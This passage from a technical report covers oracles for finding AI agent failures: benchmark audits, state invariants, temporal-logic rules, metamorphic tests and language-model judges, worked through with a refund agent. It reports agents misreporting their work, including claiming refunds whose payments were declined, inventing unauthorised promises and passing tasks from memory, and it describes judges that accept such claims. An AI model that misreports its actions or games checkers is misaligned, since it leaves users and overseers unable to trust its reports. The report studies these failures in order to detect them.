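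- 35.5% had tests that insisted on particular implementation details, like the function name in pylint.
- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description never mentioned, like the two additional sympy issues.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, but the audit did not cover the other 362, so 16.4% is the overall rate only if none of those has such faults. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and runs 484 of the 500 problems.

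OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit that started from all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and two separate reviews examined those. In the first, investigator agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Unlike the 59.4%, this is a share of the whole public set, but the true share would be higher if the filter missed any broken tasks.

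Models can pass broken tasks. The best models were passing 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so they failed fewer than 20% of the tasks. Even by the lower count, 27.4% of the tasks were broken, so the models must have passed some of those. One reason is that some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers identified this fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the investigator agents in only 4.1%, so it may be easier to overlook than other faults.

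A model can also pass an unfair test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

### Why often-failed tasks have more faulty checkers

Auditors find so many faults among often-failed tasks because a faulty checker is itself a reason for failing often. Let b be the share of tasks whose checker rejects correct work, and suppose that the agent always fails those. Let f be the agent's failure rate on the remaining tasks. Among the failed tasks, the share with a faulty checker is

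b / (b + (1 − b) × f)

With faulty checkers in 10% of tasks, the result depends heavily on how good the agent is.

| Failure rate on sound tasks (f) | Share of failed tasks with a faulty checker |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 15% | 43% |
| 5% | 69% |

The checkers are the same in all three rows. A better agent fails fewer of the sound tasks but just as many of the broken ones, so broken tasks make up a larger share of its failures. A benchmark that worked tolerably well for weak agents can therefore become misleading for strong ones, even if nobody changes it. OpenAI began its audit when the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it wanted to know whether the models or the tests were responsible for the slow progress.

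A failure search deliberately selects tasks that the agent fails, so it drifts towards checkers that can't be satisfied as well as towards impossible tasks. Variations on a task with a faulty checker usually inherit the checker and its fault. Some searches start from tasks that are already suspect. Huang and colleagues, for example, choose benchmark tasks that the agent has already failed once. In 255 of their 1,451 rounds of building tests, their reviewer found a checker that imposed an unstated requirement.

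Running the reference solution won't expose these faults. Every original fix in SWE-bench passes its own tests, including the one that introduced `get_annotation`, because the fix and the tests came from the same change. Seven months before OpenAI published its audit, Zhu and colleagues judged the tasks in SWE-bench Verified solvable because each had a real fix behind it.

Auditing tasks that agents often fail is a good way to find checkers that reject correct work. It is less likely to find checkers that accept bad work, because they make their tasks look easy, and those tasks are rarely audited. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents could pass about 5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the issue. To find such faults, someone has to read runs that the checker passed.

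## Checking invariants and rules over the whole run

A stored answer of $90 goes out of date when the search lowers the price of the headphones to $75. Some requirements stay correct after such a change because they don't contain a stored answer.

### Conditions that must hold at every step

A state invariant is a condition on the environment's state that must hold at every step of a run. For the refund agent, one such invariant is

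for every order: total refunded ≤ amount paid

A program reads both amounts from the database after each tool call and compares them. After the price change, it compares refunds with $75 without anyone editing the rule, so it flags a $90 refund or a second payment of $75.

Checking at every step can reveal failures that a check of the end result would miss. Suppose the agent pays the refund twice, then notices and reverses one payment. The total is correct when the run ends, but the shop was missing the extra money for a while, and the reversal might have failed. The tester has to decide beforehand whether a repaired mistake counts as a failure.

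The program should also check the state before the agent's first action. If an order already has a $75 refund and the search lowers the order's price to $60, the database breaks the invariant before the agent acts, and every run in that configuration would be a spurious failure.

### Rules about the order of actions

An invariant looks at one state at a time, so it can't easily express that the agent must verify a customer's identity before paying. That takes a property specification, a formal rule about the order or content of actions over a whole run. The usual language for such rules is linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced for computer programs in 1977. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this logic and its variants as the main specification language for agents' plans. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

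- G *p*: *p* holds at every step from now on.
- F *p*: *p* holds now or at some later step.
- *p* W *q*: *p* holds until *q* happens, and if *q* never happens, *p* holds to the end.

With ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then", two rules for the refund agent look like this:

- **¬refund W verified.** The agent pays no refund until it has verified the customer's identity. If it never does, it never pays.
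- **G(error → F(retry ∨ report)).** Whenever a tool returns an error, the agent later retries the call or reports the problem.

The first rule has a gap. If two customers share a name, the agent could verify one and pay the other without breaking the rule. The rule needs a variable: for every customer *c*, the agent must not refund *c* before verifying *c*. The second rule has a similar gap, because the agent could satisfy it by retrying the order lookup after a payment fails.

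*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a rule language with variables that can stand for, say, any customer in a run. It records each step's tool name, arguments, result and position in the run. To check a rule about every customer, a program finds the customers that occur in the run and evaluates the rule separately for each one. The same run always gets the same verdict, which isn't guaranteed when a language model judges it.

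### When the verdict is final

A checker can confirm that the agent broke a "never" rule as soon as it happens, but it can confirm that the agent broke an "eventually" rule only when the run ends. For example, an overpayment violates a rule against overpaying no matter what the agent does later, while an agent that hasn't yet answered the customer may still do so before the run ends.

| Rule | A violation is certain | Compliance is certain |
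|---|---|---|
| Refunds never exceed the payment | at the first excess refund | at the end of the run |
| No refund before verification | at the first unverified refund | when the agent verifies the customer |
| The customer eventually gets a reply | at the end of the run | at the first reply |
| Every tool error is eventually retried or reported | at the end of the run | at the end of the run |

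A search can stop a run as soon as it breaks a "never" rule, which saves compute, but the tester won't see what else would have gone wrong. Elkoussy and Perez also check their rules during a run, before each tool call, but leave "eventually" rules until the run is over.

When a run ends, the simplest convention is to count every unmet "eventually" requirement as a violation. This is fair if the agent ended the run, but less fair if the program stopped the agent at a 40-step limit and the payment tool had returned an error at step 39. The tester can record such runs as undecided, like the configurations in which AIProbe's planner ran out of time. Alternatively, the tester can set a deadline, which turns the requirement into a rule that the agent must never let more than five steps pass after an error without a retry or a report. A deadline also catches an agent that reports a failed payment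 only after telling the customer for 30 steps that her money is on its way, but an agent with a good reason to wait would break it too.

### How rules give wrong verdicts

A run passes the rule about tool errors if no tool returns an error. Logicians call this a vacuous pass. Suppose a search injects an error in 40 of 1,000 runs and the agent ignores it in 10 of those. Then 99% of all runs pass, but the agent fails in 25% of the runs that test the rule. If the search then injects errors in 400 runs, violations will rise from 10 to about 100, although the agent hasn't changed. A tester should therefore report how many runs triggered each rule as well as how many broke it.

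Elkoussy and Perez found vacuous passes when they asked models where to find functions in 16 Python code bases. Their rule required every name, file path and number in an answer to have appeared in tool output. When they told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Most of the additional passes were refusals, which contained nothing to check.

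Other rules are too strict because they leave out a legitimate exception. The identity rule flags an agent that refunds a customer who has already logged in with a password, even if the shop's policy accepts the login as proof of identity. Sometimes it is unclear whether an exception exists. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) discusses agents that do simple arithmetic themselves although their instructions require a calculator tool. If the sum is right, some developers will regard the skipped call as sensible and others as a violation. The paper suggests that policies should explicitly separate mandatory rules from optional guidance. Oracle developers would then also know which instructions to turn into rules.

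A rule can also give a wrong verdict because the log lacks the event it refers to. A rule that requires a call to the `verify_identity` tool will wrongly flag a run in which the agent verified a customer by asking for her postcode and comparing it with her record. Missing events can hide failures too. If the payment tool times out after sending $90 and the agent tries again, the agent's log contains one error and one successful refund. A program that adds up the successful calls gets $90, but the payment provider's records show $180, so the invariant has to be checked against those records.

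For events that occur only in conversation, a language model can supply the missing labels. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) uses models to decide whether individual statements, such as "the agent has told the customer about the error", are true, and a formal procedure then checks the order of events. The paper reports that models label these statements very accurately, but any labelling mistake still carries over into the verdict, however carefully the rule is written.

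### Following the rules without doing the task

Invariants and temporal rules detect violations, but a run without violations may still have left the task undone. An agent that does nothing satisfies most of these rules, because it never pays a refund before verification, never overpays and never ignores an error.

Adding a rule that the agent must eventually pay the refund doesn't avoid the problem. The rule has to state when a refund is due and how much it should be, so it needs the same expected result as a task checker, and that result can go out of date in the same way.

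In a benchmark by Elkoussy and Perez, seven models worked through set procedures with simple arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but satisfied only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence of tool calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score (0.87 against 0.74, where 1 is perfect) but gave the right answer in only 43% of runs. A search that checked only the rules would have focused on different runs from one that checked only the answers.

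Elkoussy and Perez derived the required order from a reference solution for each task, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's violations don't show that it failed in most of its runs. They suspect that many violations came from models taking shortcuts, such as making calls in parallel that should have come one after another. This may be harmless with arithmetic tools, but paying a refund in parallel with the identity check is not.

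### Comparing related runs

All of these rules depend on someone knowing what the agent should do, whereas a metamorphic relation only requires knowing how a change should affect the agent's behavior, if at all. If the search renames a customer from Anna Berg to Maria Costa in the database, the emails and the conversation, the agent should treat her refund request as before. The tester doesn't need to know whether a refund is due, so the relation stays valid even when the search rewrites the refund policy. (Testers can check an oracle in the same way, since its verdict shouldn't depend on the name either.) But an agent that wrongly refuses the refund under both names still satisfies the relation.

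Mughal and Bilal illustrate metamorphic relations with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year: running it twice on the same year should give the same result. Agents often break even this relation. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that one of two independent runs succeeds and the other fails is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

| Success rate | Chance that two runs of an unchanged task disagree |
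|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, a search that compares one run before the renaming with one run after it will flag about 320 of 1,000 pairs as disagreeing, even if the name has no effect. A real effect hardly stands out, because even if the new name lowered the success rate from 80% to 60%, the disagreement rate would rise only from 32% to 44%.

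The tester therefore has to compare rates instead of individual runs. Suppose the agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs with the old name and 66 of 100 with the new one. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 100) ≈ 0.062

The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 26 points. The new name probably lowers the success rate, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The tester would need about 290 runs with each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the test would flag about one harmless renaming in 20.

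Few searches can do hundreds of runs for every change. Testing whether names matter in general takes fewer runs if they are spread over many tasks. The tester runs 1,000 different tasks once with the original name and once with a new one, then counts how many pairs go from success to failure and how many from failure to success. If the agent's success rate is 80% and names have no effect, each count should be about 160. If renaming lowers the success rate to 72%, the expected counts are 224 and 144, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. This measures the average effect of renaming but doesn't identify the tasks or names responsible.

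The tester can make the same comparison without judging success, which preserves the main advantage of a metamorphic relation. For example, they can compare how often the agent pays a refund under each name. The result applies to a change in the configuration and can't show which individual runs failed.

### Rules written by people and by language models

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a simple format for rules that stop agents from doing harm. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a bank transfer (the trigger) and the recipient is not a family member (the condition), the program asks the user to confirm (the response). A failure search can use the trigger and condition alone as an oracle.

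Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and checked its programs against handwritten rules. The rules flagged 333 programs, but Wang and colleagues examined these and found 58 harmless, which put the rules' precision at 83%. All 58 came from four categories, in which every flag was spurious. In one of them, the rule flagged 24 programs for converting stored data back into Python objects, which can run malicious code, but the data was harmless. Reading two or three flagged programs for each rule would have exposed the problem. Because all the instructions were risky, the experiment can't show how often the rules would flag ordinary work.

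They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. These caught 87% of the risky code, and some of the misses occurred because o1 copied the examples too closely. Its rules covered the configuration files mentioned in the prompt but not similar ones. For a household robot, o1 turned a vague instruction about not pouring liquids unsafely into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The robot results are hard to interpret because 95.56% is the share of risky cases stopped in the paper's main text but precision in its abstract. The paper also gives a recall of 70.96%, but recall normally means the share of risky cases caught (sensitivity in this report), which is the main text's definition of the 95.56% figure.

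Models have improved a lot since o1. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) claims that language models can generate temporal rules automatically from policies in plain language, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* says that such translation still leaves a gap between what the text means and what the formula requires. Elkoussy and Perez avoid translation by writing rules directly in terms of the agent's tools. They could generate the rules for their benchmark from reference solutions, but they expect that a company would need experts in its field to write them. They did not study how mistakes in the rules affect the scores.

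The most detailed evidence on generated oracles comes from robotics. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests oracles for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Existing benchmarks check only the final state in a simulator. MANGO uses several language models to break an instruction such as "store the bottle of water in the fridge" into steps: open the fridge, pick up the bottle, put it inside, close the fridge. It then writes a condition for each step and specifies which steps must come before others.

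MANGO generated 340 oracles for 34 tasks, and Valle and colleagues tested only the 303 that would run in the simulator. In 2,814 executions, the generated oracles agreed with the benchmarks' hand-written ones 91% of the time. The table breaks down the 263 disagreements using the per-task results and the causes that Valle and colleagues identified.

| Cause of the disagreement | Verdict of the generated oracle | Number |
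|---|---|---|
| It checked the wrong object | failure | 8 |
| It called a simulator function with incorrectly filled-in parameters | failure | 85 |
| The benchmark missed a real mistake | failure | 25 |
| Unrealistic simulator physics | failure | 38 |
| No cause given | failure | 10 |
| Unrealistic physics or faulty benchmark checks | success | 97 |

The paper's text gives 48 for the third row, but the per-task results for the tasks it lists add up to 25. Only the first two rows, about a third of the disagreements, are clear errors in the generated oracles. In the third row, the generated oracles did better than the benchmark. In one case, a robot left a bottle outside a cabinet and then pushed it in by closing the door, which satisfied the benchmark's check of the final state.

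The last row is more debatable. In 48 of the 97 cases, an object bounced out of its container after the robot had put it in. Valle and colleagues attribute this to the physics and consider the task achieved. But the generated oracle apparently required only that the object be in the container at some point, not at the end, so it would probably also pass a robot that knocked the object out again.

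Agreement of 91% would not be good enough for many searches. Measured against the benchmarks' verdicts, the generated oracles had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 84%. Their precision was 91%, partly because 63% of the executions in the sample were failures. If only 10% had been failures, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 40%.

The simulator functions that the conditions used also had faults. One measured an object's height from the ground, so it classified objects lying on a table as lifted. Before Valle and colleagues corrected this function and another, the generated oracles correctly identified the first failed step in about half of the failures inspected. After the corrections, they did so in 78% of 336 failures.

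Mughal and Bilal's review suggests that language models more often write oracles that are too weak than too strict. Of the 83 studies reviewed, 38 reported weak or missing assertions, which lead to missed failures, and 11 reported overstrict ones, which lead to spurious failures. Mughal and Bilal warn that how often studies report a problem may not match how often it happens. Many studies also discard any new oracle that reports a failure on behaviour known to be correct. This could distort the counts, because it removes overstrict oracles but keeps weak ones.

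Weak oracles can score better on simple quality measures. When Valle and colleagues removed the part of MANGO that builds a library of basic steps, the share of oracles that ran on one benchmark rose from 80% to 99%. Most of the new oracles left out intermediate steps and mainly checked the final state, which is easier to program. Finding such weaknesses requires testing oracles on real faults, and only 13 of the 83 studies tested theirs with deliberately inserted ones.

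## Using a language model to judge the run

Suppose the refund agent correctly refuses a late request, then adds that the shop will accept the customer's next return whatever its date. The database stays unchanged, as the task checker expects, and the agent hasn't broken any rule about payments or identity checks. But it has made the customer a promise that the shop never authorised. To catch this, the oracle has to check the text of the reply, usually with a language-model judge.

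*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this gap on a simulated refund desk. The experiment copies correct runs and inserts one fault into each copy. In 50 of the copies, the fault is an invented sentence in the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the records. Eight code rules covering such things as the order of steps, the amounts and the customer's identity caught none of the 50, because none of them checks the reply.

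Other requirements also leave no trace in a database. An agent that tells a caller what her husband has ordered for her birthday does harm, but no field records it. An agent may also misread what the customer wants, for example by issuing store credit to someone who said she would take it only if a refund was impossible. When Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 judge customer-service runs on such points, all three agents scored 100% on tone, but their scores differed on respect for the customer's stated wishes. In the airline tasks, GPT-5 scored 97% on that criterion and Mistral-Large-3 scored 74%.

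### What the judge gets to see

Consider a run in which the agent claims a refund that the database lacks.

1. The agent checks the customer's identity, finds the headphones order and confirms that the policy allows a refund.
2. It calls the payment tool, which returns a long record with the status "declined" near the end.
3. It tells the customer that her $90 is on its way.

Whether a judge can catch this depends on what the tester shows it.

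| Material | Evidence of the failure |
|---|---|
| Final reply | none, since the reply would look the same after a real refund |
| Full transcript | the word "declined" in the tool's response |
| Screenshots | only if one of them shows the status |
| Environment state after the run | the order has no refund |

Mohammadi compared a judge that saw only the request and the reply with one that saw every step and was told to check each one. Both used the same fairly small model, Qwen2.5-14B. The reply-only judge could not distinguish 200 faulty runs from correct runs with matching replies, and it also flagged 33 of 100 correct runs. The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

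The judge's instructions also affected what it flagged. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only about the reply, it still flagged every refund that the agent had paid without checking eligibility or in the wrong amount. But it flagged only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order twice and never read the policy.

Giving a judge more screenshots doesn't always make it more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 smartphone runs that people had labelled. At roughly equal cost, a GPT-5-mini judge classified 91.2% of runs correctly when given 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% when given 192 tiny ones. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge, the Universal Verifier, that instead rates every screenshot for its relevance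 to each requirement, then examines only the most relevant ones for that requirement.

All of these judges work from a fixed set of material. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, distinguishes them from judges that gather more evidence through explicit checks. For the declined payment, such a judge could look up the order in the database. The search would then have to keep the environment intact until the judge finishes, and the judge should have read-only access so that it can't change the evidence.

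### The rubric and the verdict

A rubric lists what the judge should check. For the refund agent, a short one might ask the judge to answer yes, no or "not applicable" to each question and quote the evidence:

1. Did the agent respect the wishes that the customer stated?
2. Does everything it said about refunds match the attached policy?
3. Does the log show that every action it claimed to have taken succeeded?
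4. Did it promise only what the policy allows?
5. If it refused a request, did it give the correct reason?
6. Was its tone polite?

Testers often let a language model write the rubric, especially when a search generates hundreds of tasks. Rosset and colleagues found that such rubrics often contain "phantom criteria", requirements not stated in the task. For instance, a model might add a requirement that the agent offer a discount code as an apology, and the judge would then mark down every agent that doesn't. Criteria can also overlap. If the agent opens the wrong order and the rubric has separate questions about the product, the amount and the payment card, the agent will be marked down three times for one mistake.

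To fix this, they have the rubric written from the task alone, before the model sees the run, because a model that writes the rubric while judging the run tends to tailor the criteria to what the agent did. They also mark conditional criteria, like the question about refusals, and leave them out of the score when the condition doesn't apply. They informally estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the improvement in the judge's agreement with people. When a search rewrites the refund policy, it also has to give the judge the new version.

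The tester then has to turn the answers into a verdict. *CUA-Universe* (2026), which trains and tests computer-operating agents, accepts runs that score above 0.75. With six equally weighted questions, the agent that claimed the declined refund could score 5 out of 6, or 0.83, and pass. To find such failures, a tester should fail any run that misses certain criteria, whatever its total score.

Rosset and colleagues give each run a score for how well the agent worked and a separate yes-or-no answer on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page gets a full score for its work and a "no" for the outcome. This distinction is useful in a failure search, which creates obstacles on purpose. Without it, the search would count some runs as agent failures when the agent could not have overcome the obstacle.

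The more criteria a rubric has, the more likely the judge is to get at least one wrong. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 smartphone runs. If a rubric has six criteria and the judge has an independent 4.3% chance of error on each, it will make at least one mistake in 23% of runs. If failing any one criterion fails the run, a single mistake is enough to wrongly fail a run that meets all six.

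Asking the judge several times helps only if its errors vary. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three calls, which tripled the cost and brought no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those runs not one of the three calls had raised a flag. (Panels of different models can also share errors, which matters more once a search optimises against them.)

Updating the software that runs a judge's model can change its verdicts, even if the prompt stays the same. After Mohammadi moved to a newer version, the reply-only judge gave the same verdict as before on only 289 of 400 runs, while the step-checking judge did so on 392. A search that lasts for weeks should therefore use the same judge software, model and prompt throughout.

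### Measured accuracy on agent runs

Most studies of judges count a success as the positive result, so their "false positive" is a missed failure in this report's terms. Rosset and colleagues present the Universal Verifier as having a false-positive rate close to zero in that sense. On 140 web runs that experts labelled, it passed 1% of the failed runs, but it also rejected 32% of the successful ones, which this report would count as false positives. The table applies the error rates from those 140 runs to a search with 1,000 runs, of which 100 are real failures. WebVoyager and WebJudge are older judges, which Rosset and colleagues tested with their original models and again with GPT-5.2.

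| Judge and model | Real failures found (of 100) | Good runs flagged (of 900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 55 | 216 | 20% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 90 | 396 | 19% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 78 | 297 | 21% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 93 | 513 | 15% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 99 | 288 | 26% |

The Universal Verifier misses almost no failures, but about three quarters of the failures it reports would be spurious. The newer model made both older judges stricter, so they found more failures but also flagged far more good runs. Strictness is an advantage when training an agent on successful runs, because discarding a good run does little harm. In a failure search, however, each good run that is flagged becomes a false report that someone has to deal with.

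Some of the failures counted as spurious may be real. On a second set of 106 runs, outside annotators judged each run before and after seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning. After seeing it, they reversed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have overlooked these failures at first, or the verifier's reasoning may have swayed them.

Judges do better in some settings. In CUA-Universe, people re-scored 480 runs that the judge had rejected and found only 25 full successes, so about 95% of the rejections were correct. Wang, Gu and colleagues found accuracies between 76% and 91% across 30 combinations of judging method and model. Their simple method, which shows the judge 48 evenly spaced screenshots, matched or nearly matched the best elaborate method with every model. But if 10% of runs fail, even a judge that is right on 91% of failed runs and 91% of successful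 ones would have limited precision, because only 53% of the runs it rejected would be real failures.

Judges have done worst on runs like the one with the declined payment. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found that in almost half of the failed airline and retail runs the agent claimed to have done what was asked. Advani tested how well five judge models could tell these runs from real successes. No judge's AUROC exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. AUROC here is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false claim of success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, so guessing gives 0.5.

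That result has two limitations. The judges ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. Advani also used the benchmark's checker to decide which runs had failed, so if the checker wrongly rejected a run, a judge that correctly passed it would be marked wrong.

These studies follow *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which systematically tested judges of web agents. It collected 1,302 runs by four models on tasks from five benchmarks. Experts labelled each run for success, side effects and pointless repetition, and the study compared the verdicts of 12 judges with those labels. A GPT-4o judge had the highest share of correct passes, but only 69.8% of the runs it passed were successes, so about three in ten were failures it had missed. It passed 83.1% of the successful runs. The experts' labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues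 re-examined 30 runs labelled as successes and, using their own guidelines, considered 8 of them failures.

An older design, ToolEmu, has a language model simulate the tools so that testers can try dangerous situations without building them (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, 2023). This adds another source of error, because a flagged failure is real only if the simulated tools behaved plausibly and the judge read the run correctly. For example, if the simulated payment tool reports a refund and later shows the order without one, the judge may blame the agent for the contradiction. If the simulation is plausible in 85% of flagged runs and the judge is right about 85% of those, only about 72% of the reported failures are real.

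### Errors that judges repeat

The judge misses many failures because it accepts the agent's own account. In one run that Lù and colleagues describe, the agent was told to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this claim. In another, a user asked the agent to buy cereal, and the judge reported a purchase although the agent had only put the cereal in the basket.

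Advani found the same tendency across whole sets of runs. On a failure scale from 0 to 1, three judges scored failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the run ended with a confident claim than when the agent admitted the problem. Removing the closing message raised the best judge's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64. Mohammadi's step-checking judge had a similar weakness when a real agent replaced the scripted one. Code checks found 13 failures in 60 runs, and the judge missed 7 of them. In all 7, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and written an answer that sounded like a resolution.

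Judges also miss evidence in long runs. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the most common cause was relying too much on the last screenshot. If an agent saves a setting and then returns to the home screen, the last screenshot doesn't show that the setting was saved. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) handles runs of hundreds of steps by dividing each task into subgoals. For every step, its judge identifies which subgoal the agent was pursuing and assesses whether that subgoal was still feasible and whether the agent made progress.

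How strictly a judge interprets the task depends heavily on the model it uses. With GPT-5-mini, most methods misjudged 48 runs, of which 30 were successes that the judges rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, most methods misjudged 78 runs, of which 71 were failures that the judges passed. In some of these failures, the agent had done only part of the task or ignored a condition, such as the requirement that the car park be the nearest one. Changing the judge model halfway through a search could therefore change the failure count even if the agent stayed the same.

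Strict judges sometimes fail a run for not meeting a requirement that nobody set, as with phantom criteria, or for not using particular words. Cao and colleagues traced some of their judge's spurious failures to agents that called a ticket "forfeited" where the policy said "non-refundable".

A run's length can also influence the verdict. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that judges comparing two runs may prefer the longer one even if the extra steps add nothing. Advani saw judges of single coding-agent runs take long sequences of calls as a sign of success although the agent had changed nothing.

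The evidence that judges favour agents from their own model family is weaker. Researchers have documented this preference when judges rate single responses, but the web runs of Lù and colleagues don't show it clearly. The table gives success rates on WebArena.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Code checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
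| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The GPT-4o judge overrated the GPT-4o agent by about 8 percentage points and the Qwen agent by 19. It ranked Qwen first, although the experts rated GPT-4o 9 points higher. Results from one judge on one benchmark can't rule out favouritism, but they show that a judge's error can vary a lot between agents for other reasons.

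### Code checkers compared with judges

The code checkers in the table erred in the opposite direction from the judge, underrating every agent. Across the five benchmarks, they passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful, so a search that used them would report many spurious failures. In one WebArena task, the checker accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected an agent that gave the name in a full sentence. But 83.8% of the runs that the checkers passed were successes, compared with at most 69.8% for the judges, so a search that used these judges would miss more real failures.

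*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) found the same pattern in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. Its annotators reviewed every run that the test scripts had passed and found no failures. They also found about 35 valid runs that the scripts had rejected. In one, the agent had saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only certain other names. Researchers who treat such scripts as the truth would count a judge as wrong for correctly passing these runs.

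Both patterns have exceptions. Code checkers that look only for an unchanged database pass agents that do nothing, and strict judges like the Universal Verifier mark many good runs as failures. A carefully written checker can also be more accurate than a judge on the task it was written for. On tasks from AndroidWorld, a smartphone benchmark, Wang, Gu and colleagues measured 94.6% accuracy for the built-in code checks and between 88.8% and 92.2% for three judge models.

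Errors in a checker's code are easier to fix than a judge's mistakes. A wrong file name makes the checker fail every run in the same way, so someone can correct it once, while a judge's mistakes may depend on the wording of a single reply. But writing a checker for each task takes work, and a search keeps changing the tasks.

A search can use code to check facts and a judge for the rest, and flag a run if either finds a problem. This helps more when the two make different errors. In Mohammadi's experiment, the eight code rules caught 200 of 300 inserted faults and the step-checking judge caught 257. Together they would have caught 259, only two more than the judge alone. The 41 runs that both missed all contained invented promises. The rules can't detect these, and by a keyword count the judge's explanation mentioned the promise in only 11 of the 41 runs, accepting it each time. Code would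 have added much more with the real agent, because the judge often missed its early stops.

The combination also reports a good run as a failure whenever either part wrongly flags it. If the code wrongly flags 5% of good runs and the judge 10%, independently, the combination will report 14.5% of good runs as failures. Each part should therefore decide only the questions it handles well. Code can establish whether the agent verified the customer, which order it refunded and how much it paid, so the judge doesn't need to assess any of these.

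For the declined payment, the judge could report only whether the agent claimed in its reply to have issued a refund, and for how much. Code would then compare the answer with the database. Reading the reply is probably easier for the judge than deciding whether to trust the agent. Invented promises are harder to handle this way, because no table lists everything the shop has not promised. The judge could still extract each promise from the reply and look for a passage in the policy that allows it, and a human could read the promises for which it finds none.

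## Testing the oracle before the search starts

Before a search begins, testers can find many mistakes in code checkers and judges by testing them on runs whose correct verdicts are already known. This usually takes little effort, whereas a mistake left uncorrected will recur during the search in every configuration that triggers it.

### Runs with a known verdict

For the refund agent, a script can play the agent's part in five controls:

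1. The reference solution must pass. The script verifies the customer, refunds $90 and tells her so. If the oracle flags this run, the task, the environment or the oracle is broken, and the other controls mean little until someone repairs it.
2. A null run must fail. The script does nothing.
3. A run that only says the right words must fail. The script writes "Your $90 refund is on its way" and pays nothing.
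4. An accepted alternative must pass. The script looks up the order twice before paying, or writes "$90.00" instead of "$90".
5. Scoring again must change nothing. The tester scores every finished run twice, then scores the whole batch in a different order. The verdicts must stay the same, and each database must still contain what the script left there.

Test builders often report how their checker scores reference solutions and null runs. *Anchor* (2026), which presents 300 tasks in business software, reports that every reference solution earned full marks and every null run earned none. In these tasks, the agent can edit the price field of a purchase order, so it could make an expensive plan look cheap by typing in a low price. The checker therefore recalculates the cost from the suppliers' offers.

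*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports the same perfect result for its analytical tasks, but notes that this shows only that the scorer and the reference solutions agree. If whoever writes the refund test misreads "within 30 days" as "fewer than 30 days" in both the reference solution and the checker, the solution will refuse a refund on day 30 and the checker will mark the refusal correct. To catch such mistakes, DMAIC-Bench has experts confirm the expected decisions.

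The reference solution and the null run are also extremes, and most real failures lie between them. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore built "near-misses" for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench by removing one step from each reference solution or changing one value slightly, as if the refund agent had paid $89. They also added harmless steps to make alternatives that should pass.

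| Result of the controls | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The null run and every near-miss fail | 89 |
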